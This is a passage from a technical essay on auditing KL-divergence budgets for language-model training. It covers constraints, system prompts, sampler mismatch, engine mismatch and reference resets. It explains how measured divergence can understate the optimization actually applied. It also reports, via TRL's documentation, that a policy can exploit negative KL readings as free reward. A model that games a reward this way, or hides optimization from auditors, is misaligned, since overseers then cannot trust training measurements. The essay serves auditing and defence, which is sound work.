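An auditor can also estimate q from masked samples by multiplying the kept masses at all positions in each sample, then averaging the products. The expected value of the product equals q, provided that every masked response finishes validly. In the two-token example, the product is 0.01 for responses starting with a and 1 for those starting with b, so its expected value is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. But if the auditor draws ten responses and all start with a, the estimate is 0.01, and the constraint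 seems to account for 6.64 bits instead of the true 3.20.

An error in this direction favours the developer, because the auditor subtracts too much from the policy's total divergence. A policy identical to the constrained reference would have a measured divergence of −3.44 bits. That negative result would reveal the mistake, but a policy that had really diverged by 4 bits would appear to have diverged by a plausible 0.56 bits.

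The acceptance rate also has to come from the base model. Kim and colleagues speed up rejection sampling by training a second model to approximate the constrained reference, then rejecting that model's invalid responses. Their theorem relates the second model's acceptance rate to how closely it approximates the constrained reference. That rate measures their sampler's efficiency and can be close to 100% even when q is tiny.

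A budget averages divergence over prompts, so an auditor has to estimate q separately for each prompt. If q is 1 for half the prompts and 0.01 for the other half, the average of log₂(1/q) is 3.3 bits. Pooling all the responses would give an acceptance rate of 50.5%, and so an estimate of only about 1 bit.

### Hiding selection in the constraint

Rejection sampling selects outputs using a pass-or-fail score as the reward. Measuring divergence from the constrained base model leaves this selection out of the budget, so a developer who can choose the constraint can also choose which selection the budget doesn't count.

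A policy that always answers B has a divergence of 1.74 bits from the raw distribution. If the developer declares that "B" is the only valid answer, the constrained reference also always answers B, and the divergence is zero.

A constraint can do the same without specifying any particular response. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the constraint is "scores in the top 0.1% on our reward model". A policy that samples from this constrained reference raises the average reward by 3.37σ. Best-of-1,000 sampling raises it by 3.24σ, with a divergence of up to 8.5 bits from the raw distribution. The constrained policy diverges from the raw distribution by 10 bits, but its measured divergence is zero when the constrained distribution is the reference.

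When responses are long, a hard constraint can hide a policy's shift from C and D towards B, because each answer can have thousands of wordings and the constraint can delete some of them instead of the whole answer. A developer could allow every wording of B, an arbitrary fifth of the wordings of C (by probability), a fifteenth of those of D, and none of A. The base model conditioned on this rule gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, exactly the same as the trained policy. The rule has a q of one third, so it accounts for 1.58 bits, which is the trained policy's max-divergence from the raw distribution. In principle, a developer can hide any policy with finite max-divergence in this way.

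Fixing the constraint before training removes most of this freedom. The developer should commit to the exact program that checks responses, because a phrase such as "valid and appropriate output" leaves room to decide later which responses qualify. If the developer prepares ten constraints and picks one after seeing the policy, an auditor can account for the choice by adding log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, as with the ten sampler settings.

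The constraint should also be independent of the reward, which takes more than leaving out any reference to a reward model. With the rewards used earlier (3 for B, 2 for C, 1 for D and 0 for A), the constraint "not A" removes the worst answer.

| Distribution | Average reward | KL from the raw distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | 1.25 | 0 |
| Base conditioned on "not A" | 2.50 | 1 bit |
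| Trained policy | 2.89 | 1.34 bits |

The constraint accounts for about three quarters of the trained policy's gain in reward. A report that the policy diverged by 0.34 bits from its constrained reference would be correct, but readers would probably underestimate how much selection occurred. The developer can easily check how much the constraint raises reward by comparing the average reward of valid raw responses with that of all raw responses.

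Reporting log₂(1/q) next to the divergence from the constrained reference is the most useful safeguard, because readers can add the two to get the divergence from the raw distribution. For a policy that always answers B, this total is 1.74 bits under any declared constraint that the policy meets. Training methods can also penalize the total. In *GrammarRL* (2026), the policy samples through a grammar mask during reinforcement learning, while the KL penalty compares it with the frozen pretrained model. If that comparison uses the pretrained model's unmasked probabilities, the total divergence can't fall below log₂(1/q).

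The separate figure, log₂(1/q), also matters for safety. Conditioning makes every valid response 1/q times more probable, where q is the acceptance rate, so this figure is also the constrained reference's max-divergence from the raw distribution. At an acceptance rate of 0.4%, a harmful but valid response becomes 250 times more likely under the constrained reference, and a policy can match that increase without using any of its budget.

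Some constraints need a fallible checker, such as a classifier that judges whether a story ends happily. If the base model rarely meets the constraint, responses that the checker wrongly accepts can make up most of the reference. Suppose 0.4% of raw responses meet the constraint, and the checker accepts all of them and 1% of the others. About 71% of the responses in the constrained reference will then be wrongly accepted ones, and a policy can produce them at that same rate without using any of its divergence budget.

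### System prompts

A developer may try to impose a constraint with a system prompt, such as "never answer A", and use the prompted base model as the reference. If the policy also receives the prompt, the behaviour that the prompt produces in the base model doesn't count against the divergence budget.

Prompting differs from conditioning on the finished response because it changes the input, and the model may then violate the constraint or change other behaviour too. Kim and colleagues treat prompting as one way to approximate the constrained reference, and they found that it appeared to lose some of that reference's diversity.

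Suppose the prompt "never answer A" changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.02, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.03. The trained policy then diverges from the prompted model by only 0.07 bits, compared with 0.34 bits from the base model conditioned on "not A". The prompt left A with some probability but also moved the model towards B, and the divergence from the prompted model doesn't include this shift.

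The prompted model diverges from the raw distribution by 1.02 bits, and the policy diverges from the prompted model by 0.07. Their sum, 1.09 bits, differs from the policy's 1.34-bit divergence from the raw distribution because the prompted model is not an I-projection. An auditor can recover the 1.34 bits by averaging the log-ratio of prompted to unprompted probability over the policy's responses, which gives 1.27 bits, and adding the 0.07. This average is also much easier to compute than q, since both probabilities come directly from the model's logits.

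System prompts are easier to game than formal grammars because developers routinely rewrite them until the results improve. If a developer tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the one with the highest reward, the measured divergence can leave out up to 10 bits of selection. It could leave out much more if the prompt contains examples of high-scoring answers.

An application may need its system prompt, and a company whose safety record comes from the prompted model has reason to use that model as the reference. The budget then applies only to that exact prompt, so the company should record the prompt's wording along with the sampler settings.

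### Conditioning on a preference

Many requirements, such as politeness and helpfulness, are matters of degree, so there is no set of valid responses to condition on. A developer can still shift probability towards responses that score well. The natural version of the constrained reference multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(reward/λ) and renormalizes. A hard constraint is a special case in which the reward is zero for valid responses and minus infinity for all others.

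*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Korbak and colleagues, explains why this is also the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ. It treats the base model as a prior over responses and "this response is optimal" as evidence, with the reward determining how strongly the evidence supports each response. Updating the prior on that evidence gives the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a stronger penalty makes the update smaller, and that a weak one amounts to treating the evidence as almost certain.

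*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the one-step proof with the penalty's weight, λ, included. The training objective is the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model. This equals a constant minus λ times the KL divergence from the updated distribution, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing that divergence.

The updated distribution is a poor reference for a budget because successful training reduces the divergence from it. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), stresses that this divergence is different from the KL penalty, which measures divergence from the base model. With the rewards above and λ = 1, the updated distribution gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.064, 0.776, 0.143 and 0.017. The base model diverges from it by 1.15 bits and the trained policy by 0.13 bits. A budget of 1 bit would therefore reject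 the base model and accept the trained policy, even though training had pushed the policy towards high rewards.

Conditioning the base model on being helpful is less neutral than conditioning it on valid JSON if a learned reward model decides what is helpful. Divergence measured from that reference doesn't count the optimization that most budgets are meant to limit, including any exploitation of the reward model's errors. A developer who uses such a reference should at least report how far it is from the raw distribution, which is 0.84 bits in this example.

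A limit on an average is a milder kind of soft constraint. Suppose a policy may answer A at most 10% of the time. The closest permitted distribution to the raw one gives A exactly 10% and keeps the other tokens in proportion, at a divergence of 0.53 bits. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that such projections always have the exponential form above. It also shows that, for any policy with the same average, the divergence from the raw distribution is exactly the policy's divergence from the projection plus the projection's divergence from the raw distribution. The trained policy never answers A, so its average is different and the two parts don't add up to the total. It diverges from the projection by 0.49 bits, and adding 0.53 gives 1.02 bits, which is 0.32 bits less than its divergence from the raw distribution. The difference comes from avoiding A more strictly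 than the rule requires, and an auditor can find it only by also measuring the policy against the raw distribution.

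## Sampling from one distribution and scoring another

Training software usually estimates KL divergence by averaging log-ratios over sampled responses. The estimate is correct only if the responses were sampled from the same distribution used to compute the policy's log-probabilities. Breaking this condition is called sampler mismatch, and developers often do it without noticing when they sample with top-k, top-p or a low temperature and then score the responses with the policy's raw probabilities.

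Let M be the distribution that the outputs come from, P the policy that supplies the log-probabilities, and R the reference. The average reading is

Σ M(y) · log₂( P(y) / R(y) )

Multiplying and dividing by M(y) inside the logarithm splits the sum in two:

average reading = KL(M‖R) − KL(M‖P)

The first term, KL(M‖R), is the outputs' actual divergence from the reference. The second, KL(M‖P), is the sampler's divergence from the policy, which is never negative. Because the second term is subtracted, the reading never exceeds the first term, and it is negative whenever KL(M‖P) is larger than KL(M‖R).

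The trained policy from earlier sections hardly shows the problem. It gives B and C 0.99 of the probability, so top-2 sampling changes little, and the measured divergence is 1.37 bits when the actual divergence of the outputs is 1.39. The problem is clearer with a flatter policy, so suppose training has moved A, B, C and D to 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The sampler keeps the top two tokens. B and C tie for second place, and the table assumes the sampler keeps B.

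| Token | Reference | Policy | Top-2 sampler | Log₂(policy/reference) | Log₂(sampler/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.545 | −0.74 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.455 | −0.26 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.74 | never sampled |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.00 | never sampled |
| Average over outputs | | | | **−0.52** | **0.34** |

The logged divergence is −0.52 bits, but the outputs actually diverge from the reference by 0.34 bits. Truncation removes C and D, the two tokens that training made more likely, so the logged average includes only negative log-ratios. Without truncation, the same policy would diverge by 0.30 bits. If the sampler kept C instead of B, the logged divergence would be −0.07 bits and the actual divergence would be 0.80 bits.

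With truncation, the error is the average of −log₂ of the policy's probability mass that truncation keeps. In the example that mass is 0.55, so the error is 0.86 bits. The error has the same limits as the divergence that truncation adds when measured from the raw distribution. Top-p 0.9 therefore limits it to at most 0.152 bits per token, while top-k sets no useful limit.

When the model is untrained, P and R are identical, so every log-ratio is zero whatever the sampler does. In the running example, greedy decoding from the base model has a real divergence of 1 bit, but the measured divergence is zero.

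### Negative readings as free reward

TRL is Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. An older page of its documentation, *Training FAQ*, warns about negative KL readings. In the training it describes, the total reward is the reward model's score minus β times the KL reading, so a negative reading adds to the reward. According to the page, this bug may be much easier for a policy to exploit than the real reward function, and the KL term can grow until the real reward hardly matters.

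Hugging Face gives two ways for the average to become negative. One is top-k sampling, where the policy flattens its distribution as in the example above. The other is a minimum length, which blocks the end-of-response token until the response is long enough. Hugging Face says the policy makes the end token very unlikely, but this can't produce a negative average, because it raises the probability of the tokens the sampler can choose. The policy lowers the average by making the end token more likely.

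Suppose the base model gives the end token a probability of 0.05, and the policy raises this to 0.90 while keeping the other tokens in proportion. While the sampler blocks the end token, the policy writes exactly what the base model would write under the same rule. But each token's policy probability is only 0.10/0.95 of its reference probability, so each token has a reading of −3.25 bits. With a minimum length of 50 tokens, the total over those tokens is −162 bits.

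The page recommends turning off top-k, top-p and the minimum length, and keeping the KL between 0 and 10. If the sampling distribution differs from the one being scored, a KL reading of 5 could mean a true divergence of 5, or a true divergence of 15 underestimated by 10.

According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, TRL's main trainer for reasoning tasks, GRPOTrainer, now samples at temperature one without truncation by default. If a developer turns truncation on, the trainer doesn't correct for it. One configuration in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which shows how to reproduce published methods in TRL, truncates with top-p 0.99 and top-k 100. That configuration has no KL penalty, so an incorrect KL reading couldn't affect the reward.

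When a developer does use a KL penalty, TRL estimates it from each sampled token as

R/P − log(R/P) − 1

This quantity, called K3, is never negative, so the policy can no longer earn reward by pushing the reading below zero. Its average equals the KL divergence under exact sampling, but not under truncation. In the example, K3 averages 0.13 bits, although the KL divergence is 0.34 bits for the outputs sampled with truncation and 0.30 bits for the untruncated policy.

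By default, TRL also multiplies this estimate by an importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. The ratio corrects for policy updates made since the batch was generated, but it can't account for tokens that the sampler removed. Even with the exact ratio P/M, the estimate in the example is 0.07 bits, because C and D are never sampled.

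A better estimate sums the KL terms of all tokens in the vocabulary at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. This full sum can't be negative, and in the example it gives the correct 0.30 bits for the policy, but it takes a lot of memory. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, sum over only the most likely tokens and report that the result closely tracks the exact value. The approximation depends on a few tokens holding most of the probability. In the flat example, the KL terms of the top two tokens sum to −0.29 bits. Even a full sum covers only the positions that the sampler reaches.

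### Which log-probabilities the engine returns

An auditor who wants the real divergence of the outputs can set vLLM to return the policy's processed log-probabilities, which are the ones the sampler uses, instead of the default raw ones. The table shows the result of each combination for the same top-2 outputs. The "processed" reference applies top-2 truncation to the base model as well.

| Policy log-probabilities | Reference log-probabilities | Average reading |
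|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | −0.52 bits |
| Processed | Raw | 0.34 bits |
| Processed | Processed | 0.02 bits |
| Raw | Processed | −0.84 bits |

The second row is the outputs' divergence from the raw distribution, and the third is their divergence from the truncated base model. Either can be correct, depending on which reference the developer has declared. The third row is finite only because the policy and the base model happen to keep the same two tokens. The other two rows are not divergences between any two distributions.

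Raw values, taken from before truncation, can also hide the mismatch. Developers commonly check for it by comparing the probability that the learner (the model copy being trained) gives each sampled token with the probability that the engine reported. Wang and colleagues point out that the ratio of the two is one for every token if the engine reports raw values. A correction based on the ratio then does nothing, and the developer sees no sign of a problem.

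Users can be unsure which values vLLM returns. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a developer reports worse reward curves after an upgrade, and a reply suggests that the new version had started returning processed values. That doesn't match vLLM's documented default, so the reply is weak evidence about the cause. Setting the mode explicitly and recording it removes this uncertainty.

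### How sampler mismatch changes training

The mismatch also affects what the policy learns. For each prompt, the usual method draws a group of responses and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. It then raises the log-probabilities of tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers those in responses with negative advantages. With exact sampling, adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change the average update, because the constant's effects on different tokens cancel.

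When the sampler doesn't match the policy, the effects of a constant don't cancel. Wang and colleagues show that a constant c changes the logits, on average, by c times the learning rate times (M − P), where M is the sampler's distribution and P is the policy's. Suppose the policy is still the base model and the sampler uses top-p 0.9, which removes token D. With c = 1, the logits of A, B, C and D change in proportion to 0.026, 0.016, 0.008 and −0.050, so D becomes less likely and the policy moves toward the sampler. A negative constant moves the policy away from the sampler and makes D more likely, even though D never appeared in any response.

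Their sign law generalizes this. A sampler is sharper than the policy if it favours tokens more strongly the more likely they already are under the policy. Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below one are all sharper in this sense. With any sharper sampler, a small positive constant lowers the policy's entropy and a small negative one raises it. Temperatures above one reverse both effects. When a high temperature is followed by truncation, the effect has no fixed sign.

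Advantages within a group add up to zero, but a constant can still arise from how tokens are weighted. Many training programs weight every token equally, which gives long responses more influence. Long responses also fail more often, so the average advantage per token is slightly negative. In a common variation, the developer excludes responses that hit the length limit but still counts them as zeros in the group's average, so the remaining responses have positive advantages on average.

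Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-2B, the two-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, with the same truncated sampler (top-k 20, then top-p 0.95) and problems from the MATH training set. Each step used 16 groups of 8 responses. Over 15 steps, excluding over-length responses lowered entropy by 0.0094 nats per step, and counting them as failures raised it by 0.0119. With exact sampling, entropy fell under both rules, by 0.0004 and 0.0011 nats per step respectively. Compared with the truncated sampler, sampling at temperature 1.2 without truncation reversed the effect of each rule in all three repetitions, as the law predicts.

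Importance ratios, the standard correction for training on another distribution's samples, removed only 2% of the difference between the two rules. Under truncation, the exact ratio P/M equals the kept mass, which averaged 0.99 in these runs, so weighting by it reduces the drift by only about 1%. Four clipped updates per batch, a common way to reuse samples, made the difference seven times larger.

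The drift can also reinforce itself, because as a policy moves away from a truncated sampler, its tail grows, truncation removes more, and the next push is stronger. In longer runs that counted over-length responses as failures, held-out accuracy fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. Adjusting the advantages to average zero per token only delayed the collapse, because failed responses pass through less confident positions, where the drift is stronger. With the same adjustment but exact sampling, accuracy reached 68% to 71% after 100 steps.

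Wang and colleagues started with a nine-billion-parameter model that had already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch. They trained it for ten more steps under several conditions, running each condition four times, and tested the resulting models on 300 held-out problems. The reward also penalized long answers. "Renormalized" means that the learner computed its log-probabilities over only the tokens that truncation keeps.

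| Sampling during training | Learner | Held-out accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 78.7% | |
| Truncated | Uncorrected | 75.3% | +0.215 nats |
| Truncated | Average advantage set to zero | 83.5% | +0.016 nats |
| Truncated | Renormalized | 84.2% | +0.035 nats |
| Exact | Uncorrected | 84.0% | +0.007 nats |

The gap between the uncorrected and renormalized learners is better established than the fall from the starting point. It was positive in all four repetitions, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 15.1 points. The starting accuracy comes from a single evaluation with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 3.4-point fall could partly be noise. Some of the corrected runs' gains may also be recovery from damage in the first 20 steps. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the drift had the same sign as in the 2B model and a similar size, but entropy responded only about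 an eighth as much.

None of these runs had a KL penalty, so they show that sampler mismatch can damage training, but not that a policy exploited a divergence budget. The divergence measured for a budget would still have been far too low in the collapsed 2B runs. Their average entropy rose above 4.4 nats per token, but a distribution over the twenty tokens the sampler kept can have at most 3.0 nats, so a large share of the probability must have been on tokens the sampler excluded.

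A KL penalty can also cause the drift. If the program puts β times the sampled log-ratio directly into the loss, each update lowers the log-probability of the sampled token, just as subtracting β from every advantage would. With exact sampling, these changes average to zero and do nothing useful. With truncated sampling, the sign law implies that they flatten the policy, which lowers the KL reading further. Ordinary gradient descent would thus move the policy towards the bug that TRL's older page describes.

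### Removing the mismatch

The simplest fix is to sample from the model's full distribution at its original temperature, but this means training on the tail tokens that truncation was meant to avoid. If only the temperature differs, the learner can divide its logits by the sampling temperature so that it scores the distribution it samples from. In the 2B runs at temperature 0.7, this removed all but 2% of the difference between the two rules. There is then a choice of whether to divide the reference's logits too, which would change the reference from the raw distribution to a temperature-scaled one.

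For truncation, the learner can renormalize over the kept tokens, which some programs find by recomputing the kept set from the learner's logits. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.logits sampling utils* documents a NeMo-RL function for this, modelled on vLLM's top-k and top-p code. Small numerical differences between the engine and the learner can change the set. In Wang and colleagues' runs, about 0.06% of sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set, so they added each sampled token back. Without that step, at this rate, about 45% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one token with a log-probability of minus infinity.

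Mask replay avoids the problem by recording which tokens the sampler kept at each step and giving the learner the same list. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 all use it. TRL includes another technique from DeepSeek-V3.2 with a similar name, off-policy masking. It drops whole responses that have a negative advantage and that the current policy has become much less likely to produce.

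In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) correct the update instead of the probabilities. They consider a task where every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. With a mismatched sampler, training still pulls the policy towards the sampler. The program then copies the new weights to the sampler, but the sampler stays biased relative to the policy, so the pull never stops. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't solve this, because a half-finished response still has a positive expected advantage if it is going well and a negative one if it contains a mistake.

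The score in the method's name is the gradient of a token's log-probability. Score centering subtracts the average score under the sampler:

centred score of y = ∇log P(y) − Σᵥ M(v) · ∇log P(v)

The centred scores average to zero over the sampler's outputs at every position, which removes the pull. To save memory, Marek and Ryabinin store only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens and approximate the rest from the learner's distribution. They tested the method mainly on samplers running at reduced numerical precision, with models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. It matched or beat methods based on importance ratios, and its advantage grew as precision fell. When the loss of precision was mild, uncorrected training did equally well over 800 steps.

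They also state that exact importance ratios remove the drift, which seems to contradict the 98% figure, but the two cases differ in support. A low-precision sampler can still produce every token, so reweighting can restore the right average. Truncation removes some tokens, and reweighting the rest cannot replace them.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a truncated sampler, score centering gives exactly the same update as renormalizing. The developer has to use the sampler's processed probabilities, because with raw probabilities M and P look identical and the correction is zero.

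However, the two methods affect a divergence budget differently, because score centering changes only the update. The table shows each correction applied to the flat policy with top-2 sampling.

| Correction | Drift in training | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full | −0.52 bits |
| Token-level importance ratios | Multiplied by 0.55 | −0.29 bits |
| Score centering | None | −0.52 bits |
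| Mask replay for the policy, raw reference | None | 0.34 bits |
| Mask replay for both | None | 0.02 bits |
| Exact sampling | None | 0.30 bits |

A developer who adopts score centering can therefore have stable training and still report a negative divergence.

### How common the mismatch is

Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers in 18 reinforcement learning frameworks. Most of the trainers sample at temperature one without truncation by default, so the mismatch appears only if a developer changes the settings. If a developer turns on truncation, four trainers correct for it automatically (one of them only for top-p), three offer an optional correction, and one will not run. The other eleven have no correction.

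Some default settings create the mismatch. By default, ROLL samples at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, but its learner applies none of these. Megatron-LM's training code doesn't set top-k, so the serving engine appears to take it from the model's configuration file, which specifies 20 for Qwen3. A developer who checks only the training script could therefore miss the truncation.

The 105 reports, papers and recipes mentioned earlier began as a collection of 123. Wang and colleagues excluded 18 that they had found by looking for frameworks with truncating defaults, since these would have inflated the count. The 55 that disclose their training sampler divide as follows:

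| Sampler used in training | Number |
|---|---|
| No truncation, temperature matched | 46 |
| Truncation, corrected | 2 |
| Truncation, uncorrected | 5 |
| Temperature that the learner doesn't apply | 2 |

The seven uncorrected entries are 13% of those that disclose a sampler. That percentage describes public recipes and is probably a poor guide to large commercial models, since most of their reports are among the 50 that don't disclose one. The survey also relies on reading code without running it, and frameworks change quickly; several added their corrections only in 2026.

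Wang and colleagues report another example from TRL's contributors, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with top-p 0.95 and top-k 512. Final entropy was 3.63 nats without renormalization and 0.54 with it, even though the run without renormalization already used importance ratios. These were single runs, but TRL's asynchronous trainer now replays the mask automatically.

### The same weights on two engines

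Some mismatch remains even with exact sampling. Developers usually generate text with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precisions, so rounding gives different results. Marek and Ryabinin give an extreme example in a four-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2.

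Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In an ordinary dense model, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, most were small but some were very large. A tiny numerical change can send a token to different subnetworks in the two engines, and the results then diverge through all the later layers.

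The same difference in odds changes a token's probability by a larger factor when the model is less confident in that token. If the training software gives a token twice the odds that the inference engine does, the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.01 for a token with an inference probability of 0.98, but 1.90 for one at 0.05. Exact importance ratios are correct on average, but a few very large ones can dominate an update. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that their bound on the error of an update was more than twenty times as large with exact ratios as with no correction. Developers therefore cap the ratios or discard tokens with extreme ratios. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as confidence rises. Training with it gave the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared on each of three models.

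Delay adds to the difference, because many developers keep their hardware busy by letting the inference engine continue with old weights while training moves on. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) split each token's logged log-ratio into a part caused by weight updates and a part caused by the two engines. They turned off top-p because truncation can break the assumption about support that their analysis needs. When they sent new weights to the engine only every eight steps, a KL measure of the mismatch spiked above 0.0028, and the model's test score later fell from about 0.34 to 0.14. If that measure is in nats per token, 0.0028 adds up to about 4 bits over 1,000 tokens, more than the divergence of best-of-16.

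A developer can measure how much of a budget the engines alone use up by treating the base model as the policy. The inference engine samples responses at temperature one without truncation and reports its raw log-probabilities, and the training software computes the reference log-probabilities for the same text. Nothing has been trained or selected, so the average difference between the two sets is entirely numerical. Computing both sets with the training software would give a difference of zero, however much the two engines' results differed.

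## Changing the reference after the budget is set

A developer can reset the measured divergence to zero at any time by making the current policy the new reference. Suppose training has turned the base model of the running example into the policy that produces D half the time, which diverges from the raw distribution by 1.20 bits. Once that policy is the reference, its divergence is zero, although it still produces D half the time. Under a budget of 1.5 bits, a second round of training can then produce a policy that always answers D, because that policy is 1 bit from the new reference.

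Both rounds stay within budget, and their divergences add up to 2.20 bits. The final policy's divergence from the base model is 4.32 bits, the maximum possible in this example.

### Why the stages do not add up

Each round averages its log-ratios over a different policy's outputs. The first round raised D's probability tenfold, a log-ratio of 3.32 bits, but D had a weight of one half in that round's average. The final policy always answers D, so the 3.32 bits count in full, along with 1 bit from the second round.

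Normal distributions show how fast the error can grow. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means, in nats. A stage of B nats therefore moves the mean by √(2B). After m stages in the same direction, the mean has moved by m√(2B), so the divergence from the starting point is m²B. For ten stages of 1 nat each, that is 100 nats, although the stage budgets sum to only 10.

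Repeated reward training can follow this pattern exactly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) considers training with a KL penalty of weight β and a new reference after each round. The best policy after i rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty of β/i, measured from the first model. If the reward is normally distributed under the first model, each round raises its average by the same amount, and ten rounds of 1 nat raise it by 14 standard deviations. Applying Mroueh's ceiling on the reward gain to the summed 10 nats would wrongly give a limit of 4.5 standard deviations.

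For small changes to any model's weights, the KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the change. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses the standard approximation that a change δ produces a KL of ½δᵀFδ, where F is a matrix describing how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. Doubling δ therefore quadruples the divergence. The divergences from two changes add up if the changes are in unrelated directions, and a change followed by its reverse gives zero divergence.

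Larger changes can exceed even the square law. Suppose the base model gives a particular response a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is ordinary for a few hundred tokens. The first stage raises that probability to 1%, and the second raises it to 30%. The table compares the divergences, in bits, for this path and three other two-stage paths.

| Path | Sum of stage KLs | KL from the base model | Sum of stage max-divergences | Max-divergence from the base model |
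|---|---|---|---|---|
| To D half the time, then always D | 2.20 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| To D half the time, then back to the base model | 1.91 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |
| Best-of-16, then best-of-16 again | 5.29 | 6.56 | 8 | 8 |
| One rare response to 1%, then to 30% | 2.04 | 29.1 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

In the third row, the result is best-of-256, assuming that training reproduces the selected distribution exactly and that the same reward ranks the responses both times without ties.

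The sum of the max-divergences at each stage is an upper bound on the final policy's max-divergence from the first reference. For any output, the ratio of the final policy's probability to the first reference's is the product of the ratios at each stage, so it can't exceed the product of the largest ratios at each stage. The bound is loose if later stages undo the changes made in earlier ones.

Each stage's max-divergence is hard to find because samples can easily miss the output with the largest ratio. Best-of-16 has a known limit of 4 bits. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the developer enforces a cap, and a cap of 0.1 bits per token still allows each stage up to 100 bits on a 1,000-token response. For the shifted normal distributions, the max-divergence is infinite after a single stage.

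### Where references move in practice

Periodically resetting the reference is an established technique in long reinforcement learning runs. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs. They found that the KL penalty came to dominate the training objective and shrink the updates, even with a coefficient of 0.0001, so they occasionally replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. They usually did this when validation scores stalled or fell, sometimes together with a sudden rise in KL. A divergence budget is supposed to catch such a rise, but the reset removes it from the measurement.

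They report gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains result from the whole recipe, which also included new data and changes to sampling and clipping. Part of the puzzle gain came from correct formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets more directly by comparing them with a fixed reference. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge model preferred to a reference response.

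| Task and model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

Resets helped a lot in three of the seven cases and made little difference or did worse in the others. For the smallest Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues also plotted the score against KL from the initial model and found that no fixed penalty weight matched the resets. The equivalence with a penalty of β/i describes only the ideal endpoint, so the path training takes must also affect the result.

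Preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, can also use a moving reference. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tried hard updates, which copy the policy into the reference every τ steps, and soft updates, which mix a share α of the policy's weights into the reference at every step. When they trained a Llama 3 model with DPO, a common preference optimization method, hard updates raised its length-adjusted win rate from 18.2% to 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses to general instructions.

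Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL from the original model. At equal divergence, the models trained with moving references scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, and they reached their best scores at larger divergences than the fixed-reference models did. But frequent resets could do harm. With a reset every 64 steps, a 2.8-billion-parameter model lost to its fixed-reference counterpart in 51% of comparisons and won 30%.

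A soft update never returns the measured divergence to zero, but it can hide just as much movement. With α at 0.6, one of their main settings, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by less than two steps. Zhang and Ba use a similar moving average for reasoning models. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step and the policy moves at a constant speed, the reference settles about 100 steps behind. The measured divergence then levels off while the policy keeps moving. After 1,000 steps, the policy is ten times as far from its starting point as from the reference, so by the quadratic approximation its true divergence is about 100 times the measured one.

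### Training without a KL term

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. That is a reason not to penalize the divergence, but it also makes the divergence more useful to measure. The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. The published breakdown of that gain covers the other changes but not the removal of the penalty.

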